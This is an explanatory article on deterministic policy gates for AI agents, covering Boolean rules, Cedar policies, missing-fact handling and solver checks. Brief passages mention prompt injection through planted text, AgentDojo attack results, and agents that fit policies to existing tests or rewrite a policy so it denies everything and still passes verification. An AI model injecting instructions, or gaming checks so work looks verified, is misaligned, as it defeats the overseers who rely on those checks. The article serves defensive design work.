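# Formally verified policy gates for AI agents: Boolean rules, solvers and the facts they depend on

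## What a policy gate is and what it means to verify one

A policy gate is a small program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and allows or denies each action before it runs. An agent here is an AI model that acts by calling tools such as a payment interface, a database or a cloud console. The model outputs a tool call, which is a tool's name with structured arguments, and ordinary software executes it. The gate is part of that software. It is deterministic, so the same call with the same facts always gets the same decision.

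Many of those facts are flags, which are true-or-false inputs such as `is_production` or `has_approval`. A gate that works only on flags is a formula in Boolean logic, so a separate program can either prove that no combination of flags makes the gate break a stated rule or find a combination that does. "Formally verified" should mean that a gate has such a proof, but people often use the term for something weaker.

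Commercial policy gates are recent. In 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced deterministic controls that operate outside the agent's code in a press release, *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*. A year later, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that drafts and checks rules for agents. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations that a team has not allowed, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

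### One tool call, from proposal to refusal

Oracle illustrates a conceptual design for such gates with a clean-up job. A user asks an agent to remove unused resources from a cloud account. The agent finds several machines with little load and proposes to terminate them, but one supports a production workload, meaning that a live service depends on it. A standby server, for instance, looks idle until the main one fails. Company policy forbids terminating a production machine without an approved change request.

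The agent's proposal reaches the gate as structured data, with one termination per machine. Software around the gate collects the facts relevant to each termination. Oracle lists these facts as the action type, the resource type, the environment, the tags, the requester and the approval status. For the machine in question, `is_production` is true and `has_approval` is false. The gate evaluates the rule on those values and returns DENY, with the rule that applied and an explanation, so the execution layer never submits the termination. The other terminations can proceed, and the agent can drop the blocked one from its plan or ask a person for a change request.

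Oracle notes that a denial stops the action only if someone has configured the execution layer to honor it. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, build this condition into their design, which has three steps: propose, decide and execute. The model picks an action from a fixed vocabulary, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed proposal into a tool call. The model never issues a raw call to a privileged tool.

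For an exact definition, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a gate as a function:

`g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}`

Here `args` are the arguments of the call and `db_state` is the current content of the database. The function reads its inputs and returns an answer without writing anything or calling another model. Once the surrounding software has reduced the name, arguments and state to a list of flags *x*, the gate is G(x).

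This definition excludes several safeguards that people often group with gates. Some systems have the model critique its own plan, and others have a second model judge it. In both cases a model produces the verdict, which may change from one run to the next. Output filters screen text for harmful or private content. Such a filter would pass a polite, well-formed request to terminate a machine, because only the company's records show what is wrong with the request.

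### Why people want a check outside the model

The obvious alternative to a policy gate is to put the rules in the model's instructions and trust it to follow them. Reddy and colleagues studied this approach on a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the tools do not enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool may confirm that a reservation exists and then cancel it, whether or not the fare rules permit that. With a cheap model as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error, so the task would appear to have gone well to an operator reading the transcript.

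A policy gate can guard against attackers as well as mistakes. Bhattarai and Vu point out that a language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of tokens (the units of text a model processes). The markers that separate these parts are also tokens, and an attacker can write them into a web page. They conclude that training alone can never guarantee that a model will tell commands from data. Their proof is only a sketch, and their theorem gives the attacker only a non-zero probability of success, which is compatible with a model that resists nearly every attempt. But resisting nearly every attempt is not enough for a rule about deleting production machines. Persuasive text does not affect a gate's decision unless something the attacker writes ends up setting a flag that the gate checks.

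Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made the statistical version of the case when he launched Greenlight in December 2026. According to ITWeb's report of his keynote, he said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a success rate of about 35% over 1,000 loops. If each step succeeds with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Garman's figure is slightly low, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. For a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 steps without an error, the error rate per step would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

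The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the run. Neither assumption quite holds for real agents. An agent that misunderstands a fare rule will probably get every call of that type wrong and do fine elsewhere. For a given average error rate, such clustering means more runs have no errors. Some errors are also harmless, or the agent notices and repairs them. The 37% is therefore an illustration of how small risks compound, not a measurement.

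A gate stops only errors that break a written rule, and deleting the wrong test machine may not break one. Suppose half of the agent's errors do break a rule and, generously, that the agent recovers from every refusal. The error rate then falls from 0.1% to 0.05% per step. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.9995 to the power 1,000, or about 0.61, so the run still goes wrong roughly four times in ten. A gate can prevent particular disasters, but reducing the remaining errors depends on the model. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claim in the same way. They claim authorization security, meaning that forbidden actions do not run, and distinguish it from overall safety, because a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

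### The reference monitor

The design of a policy gate dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's proposal based on the concept of a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamperproof, always be invoked, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. A policy gate applies the same design to agents and their tool calls in place of programs and their references.

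Anderson showed how a real system failed the test. On a Honeywell machine of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to read and write files through the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The supervisor could not itself serve as the monitor, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyze completely. A modern agent has a similar gap if a gate checks what it does through the cloud console but not through the command line.

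Three years later, in 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published a list of design principles that security engineers still teach. Three of them matter most for gates:

- Complete mediation: the system checks every access to every object for authority.
- Economy of mechanism: the design stays as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not reveal a security hole, because ordinary users do not try forbidden routes, so somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line.
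- Fail-safe defaults: access depends on explicit permission, and whatever nobody has permitted stays forbidden. If an administrator forgets a permission, someone complains the same day. A forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed for years.

In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms, "especially those logically impossible to defeat", could create false confidence in the system as a whole.

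### AND, OR, NOT and the truth table

Three operations are enough to write any rule over flags. *A AND B* is true when both parts are true. *A OR B* is true when at least one of them is. *NOT A* is true when A is false. Logicians write them ∧, ∨ and ¬.

Suppose an administrator sets out to write the gate for the clean-up job and begins with this: idle machines may go, and so may any machine with an approved change request. As a formula for termination calls, the draft is

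`G(x) = is_idle OR has_approval`

A truth table lists the result for every possible setting of the flags. With three flags, it has eight rows. The last column gives the result for a corrected gate, `(is_idle AND NOT is_production) OR has_approval`.

| is_idle | is_production | has_approval | Draft gate | Corrected gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | deny | deny |
| false | false | true | allow | allow |
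| false | true | false | deny | deny |
| false | true | true | allow | allow |
| true | false | false | allow | allow |
| true | false | true | allow | allow |
| true | true | false | **allow** | **deny** |
| true | true | true | allow | allow |

The two gates differ in one row, where the machine is idle, serves production and has no approval. This is Oracle's case, and the draft would have allowed the deletion.

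The company's rule about production machines is an invariant, a statement that has to hold for every setting of the flags:

`S(x) = NOT (G(x) AND is_production AND NOT has_approval)`

With the draft gate, S(x) is false in that one row, so the row is a counterexample. With the corrected gate, S(x) is true in all eight rows. A person can check eight rows by eye, but each new flag doubles the table, and thirty flags give more than a billion rows. A solver is a program that either finds flag values that make a formula true or proves that none exist, usually without checking each row.

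### Three activities that share the name "verification"

When a solver shows that S(x) holds in every row, it has proved a property of the policy, even for cases no tester would think to try. Anderson had a low opinion of testing for this reason. The Air Force's "tiger teams" tried to break into systems and could find flaws, but if a team had failed to break in, which none was known to have done, the system's security would still have been unknown. A policy proof does settle the question it addresses, but that question is about a formula rather than a running system.

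Proving that the running program implements the policy is a separate task. The program must return what G(x) returns for every setting of the flags, and it may fail to do so for mundane reasons, such as a crash. If a gate built by Reddy and colleagues crashes, the surrounding software logs the error and lets the tool call proceed. A truth table has no row for a crash, so a forbidden call could go through even if the policy had been proved correct. Anderson made the same distinction in 1972, when he asked for a proof that the model of the system was secure and also a demonstration that the implementation corresponded to the model.

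At run time, a gate evaluates one action. It takes the flags for this machine and this request and, in effect, looks up one row of the table. Oracle calls this "formal policy verification" and defines it as "checking structured action plans against formally specified policies". The check is formal in the sense that the rules are written in a formal language. Oracle says the term does not imply any proof about the AI model or the agentic system as a whole, and it treats analysis of the policy before deployment as a separate activity. Reddy and colleagues similarly label runs with gates switched on "verified", although their gates are short Python functions that no solver has examined.

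This usage is a problem because readers mistake a run-time check for a proof. If the administrator deploys the draft gate from the table and the agent proposes to terminate the idle production machine, the gate evaluates `is_idle OR has_approval`, finds it true and returns ALLOW, and the log records the policy version and the time. The system has formally verified the action in Oracle's sense, but the gate should have blocked it. The analysis that Oracle recommends before deployment could catch the error, provided that somebody had written down the rule about production machines as an invariant to check against. Determinism does not prevent such errors, because the gate applies a wrong rule the same way every time. One gate that Reddy and colleagues tested, a check on baggage changes, rejected 42 calls, and 40 of those rejections blocked changes that the correct solution to the task required.

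Garman's keynote does not separate these activities, which makes its claim seem stronger. ITWeb quotes him as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. Showing that a deployed agent cannot break a rule requires both the policy proof and the program proof. Every tool call must also pass through the gate, and the flags must be correct. If nobody has tagged a customer-serving machine as production, the gate receives `is_production = false`, and even the corrected policy allows the deletion.

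## Writing a policy as allow and deny conditions

The corrected gate for the clean-up job protects production machines, but none of its flags records who made the request, so anyone with an approved change request could terminate any machine. A fuller gate starts from the company's plain-English rule that nobody may terminate a production machine without an approved change request.

### From a sentence to a formula

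The rule covers one kind of tool call and denies it only when the machine serves production and has no approved change request. If we shorten `is_production` and `has_approval` to `production` and `approved`, the condition for denial is `production AND NOT approved`. The full rule is `NOT (production AND NOT approved)`.

A gate needs more than this, because the rule leaves open who may terminate machines in the first place. Used on its own, it would let a customer's chatbot delete every test machine. Suppose the company allows only its operators to terminate machines. The flag `operator` is true when the agent is working for one of them, and the gate becomes

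`allow = operator AND NOT (production AND NOT approved)`

| operator | production | approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | deny |
| false | false | true | deny |
| false | true | false | deny |
| false | true | true | deny |
| true | false | false | **allow** |
| true | false | true | **allow** |
| true | true | false | deny |
| true | true | true | **allow** |

Three of the eight rows end in allow. In the fourth row, the gate denies the action even though the change request has approval, because the requester is not an operator. Approval lifts the prohibition on production machines but does not give anyone permission to act.

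Without the brackets, the formula becomes `operator AND NOT production AND NOT approved`, which allows a single row and refuses an operator who has the right approval. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post about mistakes in AWS's policy language Cedar, has an example in which missing brackets grant access that should be refused. The policy should have given owners access to their own resources unless those were restricted. The missing brackets attached the restriction to the wrong branch of an if-then-else, so owners could access restricted resources too. According to Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues' *Cedar* (2024), the paper that describes the language, dropped NOTs and badly nested conditions account for four of the top 25 security weaknesses of 2023.

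### Combining many rules

A company with fifty such sentences needs a way to combine them. A common scheme sorts them into permit rules, which describe what an agent may do, and forbid rules, which describe what it may not. If P1 to Pm are the conditions of the permit rules and F1 to Fn those of the forbid rules, then

`allow = (P1 OR … OR Pm) AND NOT (F1 OR … OR Fn)`

The termination gate has one rule of each kind. When no permit rule matches, the first bracket is false and the gate denies. This is default deny, an instance of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. When a forbid rule matches, the gate denies even if permit rules also match. This is called deny overrides.

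The order of the rules makes no difference, because OR gives the same result in any order. Adding a permit rule can only turn denials into approvals, and adding a forbid rule can only do the reverse. A security team can therefore write a forbid rule that no current or future permit rule can override.

Exceptions are awkward, however, because a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. Suppose the head of operations should be able to terminate a production machine in an emergency without a change request. A new permit rule for her has no effect while the forbid rule still matches, so somebody has to edit the forbid rule. Rules can also cancel each other by accident. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum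 customers, so gold customers get no refunds.

Many firewalls work differently. They go down a list and stop at the first rule that matches. Some application frameworks do the same: in Ash, a framework for the Elixir programming language, the first decisive check in a policy fixes the result. Here is the termination policy as such a list, with a mistake in it:

1. Allow if `operator`.
2. Deny if `production AND NOT approved`.
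3. Deny everything else.

An operator's request to terminate a production machine without approval matches line 1 and is allowed. Line 2 has no effect, because line 3 would deny any request that line 2 could stop. Swapping lines 1 and 2 gives the results in the eight-row table above.

First-match lists handle exceptions well because the emergency rule can go at the top. But each rule's effect depends on every rule above it, so inserting one rule can change the effect of those below. Both schemes reduce to Boolean formulas that a solver can analyze, so the difference matters mainly to the people who edit the policy. They should also check which scheme they have, because a policy with permits and forbids doesn't always let the forbid win. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service in which a forbid wins only under a configured priority.

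### Cedar

Cedar uses default deny and deny overrides. AWS developed it, released it as open source and now uses it to check tool calls in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A request to Cedar has four parts. The principal is whoever wants to act, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to. The context is a record of other facts about the request, such as the time. Principals and resources can have attributes and belong to groups.

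Each Cedar policy is a single permit or forbid rule. The termination gate needs two:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"operator",
  action == Action::"terminate",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"terminate",
  resource
)
when { resource.production }
unless { context.approved };
```

The scope, in round brackets, limits the rule to certain principals, actions and resources. A bare word such as `resource` matches anything. The rule matches only if the `when` condition is true and the `unless` condition is false. For termination calls, the permit rule therefore amounts to `operator` and the forbid rule to `production AND NOT approved`.

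Cedar evaluates each relevant policy separately, combines the results, and returns a decision along with the policies that determined it. In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view a photo that belongs to Kevin. One policy permits her to do anything with that photo, and another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged as private. The photo has that tag, so Cedar returns Deny and lists the forbid policy as the reason. If no policy had matched, Cedar would also have returned Deny, but with an empty list of reasons. An agent's developer can use this list to tell whether an action was explicitly forbidden or just not covered by any policy.

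Developers have to decide how a tool call maps onto the four parts. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the user is the principal, the tool's name is the action, the tool's arguments go into the context, and the resource is a fixed placeholder. The machine's ID would therefore be in the context, so the forbid rule above could not look up `resource.production` without extra code.

### When a fact is missing

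A truth table assumes that every flag has a value, but a database may time out, or nobody may have recorded whether a machine serves production. Many programs treat a missing flag as false. Suppose an operator's agent proposes to terminate a production machine without approval, which the policy is meant to prevent. With that default, the gate still denies the request if `approved` is missing, but allows it if `production` is missing, because it treats the machine as non-production.

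Rewriting the formula shows why:

`allow = operator AND (NOT production OR approved)`

This version has the same truth table. `operator` and `approved` appear without a NOT, so changing either from false to true can turn a denial into an approval but never the reverse. The cautious guess for both is therefore false. `production` is negated, so the cautious guess for it is true.

A gate can also evaluate the policy with both values of a missing flag, rather than assume one, and allow the action only if both results are allow. A missing approval record then does not block the termination of a test machine, and a missing production tag does not block the termination of a machine whose change request is approved.

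Cedar treats a missing fact as an error rather than as true or false. If a policy looks up an attribute that does not exist, Cedar stops evaluating that policy and leaves it out of the decision. A skipped permit rule is harmless because it grants nothing, but a skipped forbid rule can let through an action it should have blocked. If `context.approved` is missing in the policy above, Cedar skips the forbid rule, the permit rule still matches, and the agent may terminate the production machine. If Cedar read `approved` as false instead, the forbid rule would block the termination.

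One Cloud Please reported a case of this kind. A permit rule allowed connections to every endpoint, and a forbid rule blocked the administrators' endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` was true. The application set that value for calls from the administrators' network and left it out for all others. Calls from outside therefore raised an error in the forbid rule, and Cedar let them through.

Cedar's designers chose this behavior over denying every request that raises an error, because adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones might make it refuse everything. Skipping the faulty policy is the only error mode in the source code of Cedar 4.11.0. Cedar reports the errors, so the surrounding software can turn an Allow into a Deny.

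The designers' argument is weaker for an agent gate than for a busy website, because refusing to delete a machine usually does little harm. The outage would also be smaller than their example suggests if the gate denied a request only when a forbid rule raised an error. The tests in a rule's scope cannot raise errors, and Cedar evaluates the rule's conditions only when the scope matches. A faulty forbid rule on terminations would therefore block only terminations.

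Google Cloud's *Deny policies* describes the opposite choice, in which a deny rule applies if its condition is true or cannot be evaluated. The API reference is less precise and states that the rule applies only if the condition is true, so anyone relying on this behavior should test it. The table shows how the operator's unapproved termination of a production machine would be handled under each convention.

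| Treatment of a missing fact | `approved` missing | `production` missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read it as false | deny | allow |
| Skip the rule, as in Cedar | allow | allow |
| Apply the forbid rule, as in Google Cloud | deny | deny |

### What Cedar's type checker excludes

Cedar's validator can find most such errors before anyone uses a policy. A developer first writes a schema, which lists the types of principals and resources, their attributes, and the kinds of request that each action accepts. The validator checks each policy against this schema and rejects any that misspell a name, compare text with numbers, or apply an action to the wrong kind of resource. It also warns about policies that can never match.

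If the schema marks `approved` as optional, the validator rejects the forbid rule above because the rule reads `context.approved` without first checking that it exists. The validator accepts `context has approved && context.approved`, where `&&` means AND. Cedar evaluates the right side only if the left side is true. The type checker allows a policy to read an optional attribute only after an earlier test has established that it exists.

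The type checker also checks a policy separately for each action and each combination of types, which avoids false alarms. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a policy about reading to-do lists refers to a list's readers. The type checker checks the same policy for the action of creating a list, where the resource is the whole application and has no readers. The policy's test for the action is always false in that case, so the type checker ignores the rest of the policy.

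Such checks catch mistakes that may stay hidden for a long time. One Cloud Please describes a login rule that lets people in from the primary site or, in an emergency, through a special account, but misspells the attribute for that account. Cedar doesn't evaluate the misspelled attribute while logins come from the primary site, so the rule seems to work until an emergency, when it fails.

Cutler and colleagues proved that a policy that passes validation will not raise the errors the validator covers if the request fits the schema and the entities it refers to exist. The application must ensure that both conditions hold. In an example from Cedar's documentation, an employee record has `firstName` where the schema requires `name`. A valid policy raises an error on that record, and by default Cedar does not check the record first.

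The validator also does not detect integer overflow, where a sum is too large for 64 bits. This could matter for agents because the model chooses the arguments of its tool calls. Suppose a forbid rule blocks payments where `amount + fee > 1000`. An amount of about nine quintillion could make the addition overflow, and Cedar would then skip the rule. The payment tool would probably reject such an amount, but the gate would have allowed it. Putting the limit in the permit rule avoids the problem, because an error there leads to a denial.

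### Preconditions and prohibitions

A precondition blocks an action until its condition is shown to hold. A prohibition blocks an action only once its condition is shown to hold. The forbid rule in the termination policy is a prohibition, since Cedar has to establish that the machine serves production and that approval is absent. The same requirement can take the form of a precondition:

```
forbid (
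  principal,
  action == Action::"terminate",
  resource
)
unless {
  (resource has production && !resource.production) ||
  (context has approved && context.approved)
};
```

Here `||` means OR and `!` means NOT. The rule now blocks every termination until the facts show that the machine is not in production or that somebody has approved the request. Both versions give the same eight rows unless a fact is missing, in which case the precondition denies the termination.

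Google Cloud's documentation shows two ways to write a deny rule. One rule stops everyone except project administrators from deleting projects tagged `prod`. The other stops the same people from deleting any project that lacks the tag `test`. If somebody forgets to tag a production project, only the second rule protects it.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) applies this distinction in a compiler that turns written policies into gate rules. The compiler favors preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization, because a prohibition lets a call through without warning when a fact it depends on is missing. This happened in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material an agent reads. The compiler attached a prohibition to a tool in the simulated Slack workspace, but the prohibition checked an argument called `recipient`, which the tool did not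 have, so it never fired. Attacks resulted in an executed call in 15 of 105 trials.

Yu and colleagues replaced that condition with a broader one, which blocks any target that the user has not named. Successful attacks fell to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, a drop that few businesses would accept. In many legitimate tasks, the agent finds the target by reading, and the new condition blocks these tasks too. A precondition is practical only if the fact it depends on is usually available when the action is legitimate.

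### Turning numbers, lists and text into flags

Most facts about a tool call are not true-or-false. A payment has an amount, a recipient and perhaps a message, and each needs a test that turns it into a flag:

`small = (amount ≤ 100)`

`known_recipient = (recipient is in the approved list)`

The gate can then allow a payment when `small AND known_recipient` is true. The `small` flag records only whether the amount is at most 100, so the gate treats 1 the same as 100, and 101 the same as one million. It would allow ten payments of 100 to a known recipient but reject one payment of 1,000. Limiting the running total requires a record of earlier actions. The flag also omits the currency, so 100 yen and 100 dollars get the same result unless another flag covers currency.

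The test on the recipient checks only whether the recipient is on the list, so the result doesn't show which member it is. A further problem with a list of names is that names can be reused. One Cloud Please gives the example of an employee called John who leaves the company. If a new John takes over the same user name, he gets the old John's access. Listing permanent identifiers that are never reused prevents this.

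Some facts are lists. A rule in AWS's article gives a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, unless the order contains limited-edition or seasonal products. The exception is one flag for the whole order, so a single limited-edition item rules out the discount on everything else. An empty list of product types passes because it contains nothing excluded. This is another case of the missing-fact problem, and a type checker would not catch it because an empty list is valid.

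Text loses the most information when it is reduced to a Boolean condition. Cedar can test whether a text equals a given value or matches a simple wildcard pattern, which is enough for a customer tier or a file name. In an email, a pattern can find the word "confidential" but not a paraphrase of a confidential plan.

Cedar's tests on numbers are also simple. Policies can compare, add and subtract whole numbers, and multiply them by a constant. Cutler and colleagues kept the language small so that a tool could translate every policy into a form that a solver can analyze. They contrast it with Rego, a more expressive policy language with user-defined recursive rules. Evaluating a Rego policy can take exponential time in the worst case, and no general method can decide whether two programs in such a language are equivalent.

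It also matters whether the test is in the policy or in the surrounding code. In Cedar, the policy can include `amount <= 100`, so the limit is available to both reviewers and solvers. If ordinary code computes `small` and passes only that flag to the gate, a programmer can change the limit to 10,000 without changing the policy or invalidating any proof about it.

Separate flags also lose the connections between facts. In an AWS example, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant OR. The tier can have only one value, so the rule can never match. With separate flags for `gold` and `platinum`, the truth table includes a row where both are true, so the rule appears able to match.

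## How a solver checks a policy

A truth table can prove that a policy keeps an invariant, but only if someone checks every row. A solver makes it possible to work the other way round and search for a row that breaks the invariant. To prove that G(x) implies S(x) for every x, we give the solver the formula

`G(x) AND NOT S(x)`

and ask for flag values that make it true. Any solution is a counterexample, because the gate allows the action and the invariant is false. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, and that proves the invariant for every setting of the flags.

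For the draft clean-up gate, the formula is

`(is_idle OR has_approval) AND is_production AND NOT has_approval`

The last two parts make `is_production` true and `has_approval` false. The bracket can then be true only if `is_idle` is true, which gives the bad row from the truth table. For the corrected gate, the formula is

`((is_idle AND NOT is_production) OR has_approval) AND is_production AND NOT has_approval`

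Again, `is_production` must be true and `has_approval` must be false, but now both halves of the long bracketed expression are false whether `is_idle` is true or false. The formula therefore has no solution, so the corrected gate never violates the invariant.

### Google's workload policy

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a verifier that uses the Z3 solver to run such queries on policies written in CEL, the Common Expression Language. Google expects AI agents to write and rewrite many policies, and it is concerned that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests but get other cases badly wrong.

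The example in the announcement decides whether to admit a workload, meaning a program that someone wants to run on the company's machines. It is a first-match list:

1. Allow if `is_privileged AND is_prod`.
2. Allow if `is_admin OR has_approval`.
3. Deny everything else.

Both of the first two lines allow, so their order makes no difference and the whole policy is

`G(x) = (is_privileged AND is_prod) OR is_admin OR has_approval`

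The invariant has an assumption and an assertion. If the request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, the result must be false. Four flags give 16 settings, which fit in a grid:

| Workload | No approval, not admin | Approval only | Admin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither privileged nor production | deny | allow | allow | allow |
| Privileged only | deny | allow | allow | allow |
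| Production only | deny | allow | allow | allow |
| Privileged and production | **allow** | allow | allow | allow |

The policy allows 13 of the 16. The invariant concerns only the first column, where every cell should be a denial, and exactly one cell breaks it. The query is

`((is_privileged AND is_prod) OR is_admin OR has_approval) AND NOT is_admin AND NOT has_approval`

and its only solution is a privileged production workload with neither approval nor an administrator behind it. This is the most dangerous kind of workload in the grid, and the policy lets it in unchecked. Google's verifier reports this case with an empty list of groups instead of `is_admin = false`, because the real policy works out who is an administrator by looking for "admin" in the requester's groups.

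Deleting line 1 repairs the policy. What remains is `is_admin OR has_approval`, which allows 12 settings, and the query becomes

`(is_admin OR has_approval) AND NOT is_admin AND NOT has_approval`

The bracketed part is true only if at least one of the two flags is true, and the rest is true only if both are false, so the query is unsatisfiable. Adding an approval check to line 1 instead of deleting the line would give the same 12 settings.

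The invariant is stricter than its name, though. Google called it `universal_no_unapproved_privileged_prod`, but the formula mentions neither privilege nor production. It requires the gate to deny every unapproved request from a non-administrator, including an ordinary workload in a test environment. A company that wanted such workloads to run freely might write

`NOT (is_privileged AND is_prod) OR is_admin OR has_approval`

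This policy denies only the one dangerous setting, so it does what the invariant's name describes. The verifier would still report a violation, because the policy allows the other three cells in the first column. The solver only compares two formulas, so a person has to check that the invariant's formula matches its name.

### A gate that denies everything

Suppose an AI agent assigned to repair the workload policy replaces it with a single line that denies every request. G(x) is now always false, so `G(x) AND NOT S(x)` has no solution, and the verifier reports that the invariant holds. A policy that denies everything satisfies any invariant that only limits what the gate may allow.

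A second check has to prove that the gate still allows the actions people need. If R(x) describes those actions, the query is

`R(x) AND NOT G(x)`

and a solution is a required action that the gate denies. For the workload policy, R(x) could be `has_approval`, meaning that approved workloads must get in. The deny-everything gate fails at once, with any approved request as the counterexample. The repaired gate passes, because `has_approval AND NOT (is_admin OR has_approval)` has no solution.

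*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) calls the two kinds of limit floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a bound on what it may allow. In the paper's example, a musician shares an album through a web app. One floor lets members of the album's band download any track that is not under embargo. The ceiling for downloads limits them to the band and the producer, and to tracks that are not under embargo. The policy may allow or deny any request that lies inside the ceiling but outside every floor.

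A floor and a ceiling can also contradict each other. If a request lies in the floor but outside the ceiling, no policy can satisfy both, and a solver can find such a request before anyone writes the policy. However, a solver cannot detect that a requirement is missing. In the design that Vatsa and colleagues describe, the target has no floor or ceiling for an action that the requirements never mention. If the requirements never mentioned deletion and the final policy contained a stray rule that let fans delete albums, no check against the target would reject the rule.

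AWS runs some checks that need no invariant. According to *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), AgentCore analyzes an agent's policies before deployment and looks for policies that would allow every request of a given kind, policies that would deny everything, and single rules that have no effect. These checks would catch the deny-everything gate, but they would miss a gate that denies everything except one harmless request, which takes a floor to catch.

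### Comparing two policies

The same method works for several other questions. In this table, Old and New are two versions of a policy, P is the condition of a permit rule, F is the condition of a forbid rule, C is the condition of any rule, and A is an invariant's assumption.

| Question | Formula to solve | If there is no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the gate keep the invariant? | `G AND NOT S` | The invariant always holds |
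| Does the gate allow what it must? | `R AND NOT G` | It allows every required action |
| Is the new policy at least as strict? | `New AND NOT Old` | It allows nothing extra |
| Are the two policies equivalent? | `(New AND NOT Old) OR (Old AND NOT New)` | They allow the same actions |
| Does a forbid rule cancel a permit rule? | `P AND NOT F` | The permit rule has no effect |
| Can a rule ever match? | `C` | The rule never matches |
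| Can the invariant's assumption ever hold? | `A` | The invariant is vacuous |

In the last three rows, "unsatisfiable" is bad news.

Equivalence is useful when someone tidies up a policy without meaning to change it. Google gives the example of a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production, where a port is a numbered entry point for network traffic:

`(is_prod AND port = 80) OR (is_prod AND port = 443)`

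An agent shortens it to

`is_prod AND port = 80 OR port = 443`

CEL applies AND before OR, so the `is_prod` condition now covers only port 80. The verifier reports a violation where `is_prod` is false and the port is 443. The correct short form is `is_prod AND (port = 80 OR port = 443)`. This check needs no separate invariant because the old policy serves as the specification. However, an equivalent rewrite also keeps every mistake in the old policy.

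When two policies differ, running the two inclusion queries separately shows how. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which presents an open-source tool for this, sorts the results into four types:

| Does New allow anything Old denied? | Does Old allow anything New denies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
| no | yes | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

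Google's port rewrite is more permissive. AWS has an example that goes the other way, from a photo-sharing app. The original policy let people view and comment on their own photos, and on anyone's PNG or JPEG files unless these were private:

`owner OR (image AND NOT private)`

To make this easier to read, a developer splits it into a permit rule for owners, a permit rule for image files and a forbid rule for private files. The forbid rule applies to owners too, so the result is

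`(owner OR image) AND NOT private`

The tool reports that the new policy is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. Using an `unless` clause to attach the exception to the rule for image files makes the policies equivalent. Tests for unauthorized access would probably have missed this error, because the new policy gives nobody extra access.

Whether two sets of rules are equivalent also depends on the schema. Cutler and colleagues compare one Cedar rule that lists two actions on a code repository with two rules that each match one of those actions exactly. The two versions are equivalent at first. But the rule with the list also covers any action that the schema groups under a listed one, while the two exact rules do not. When the researchers added a new action to the schema under "write to the repository", the versions were no longer equivalent, though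 no policy had changed. A team that relies on an equivalence proof therefore needs to rerun it after every schema change.

### Conflicting rules, idle rules and empty invariants

If a permit rule and a forbid rule can both match the same request, `P AND F` has a solution. In Cedar this is usually intended. The forbid rule on terminating production machines exists to override the operators' permit rule in some cases. A permit rule that a forbid rule cancels in every case is more suspicious. The two refund rules in AWS's earlier example are such a pair. The query is

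`gold AND amount < 100 AND NOT ((gold OR platinum) AND amount < 500)`

which has no solution, since every amount under 100 is also under 500.

Other rules have no effect because another rule already covers the same requests. AWS calls a permit rule "shadowed" if another permit rule allows everything it allows. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found shadowed or redundant rules in three. These applications were teaching examples, so ordinary company policies probably contain more such rules.

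A rule can match and still change nothing. For example, line 2 of the faulty first-match list for terminations has no effect on the result, but it matches when a non-operator asks to terminate a production machine without approval, so a check for rules that never match would not flag it. A more reliable test is to delete the rule and check whether the new policy is equivalent to the original. In Google's workload policy, line 1 matches in four of the 16 settings, and deleting it changes the result in one of those four, the setting where the bug occurs.

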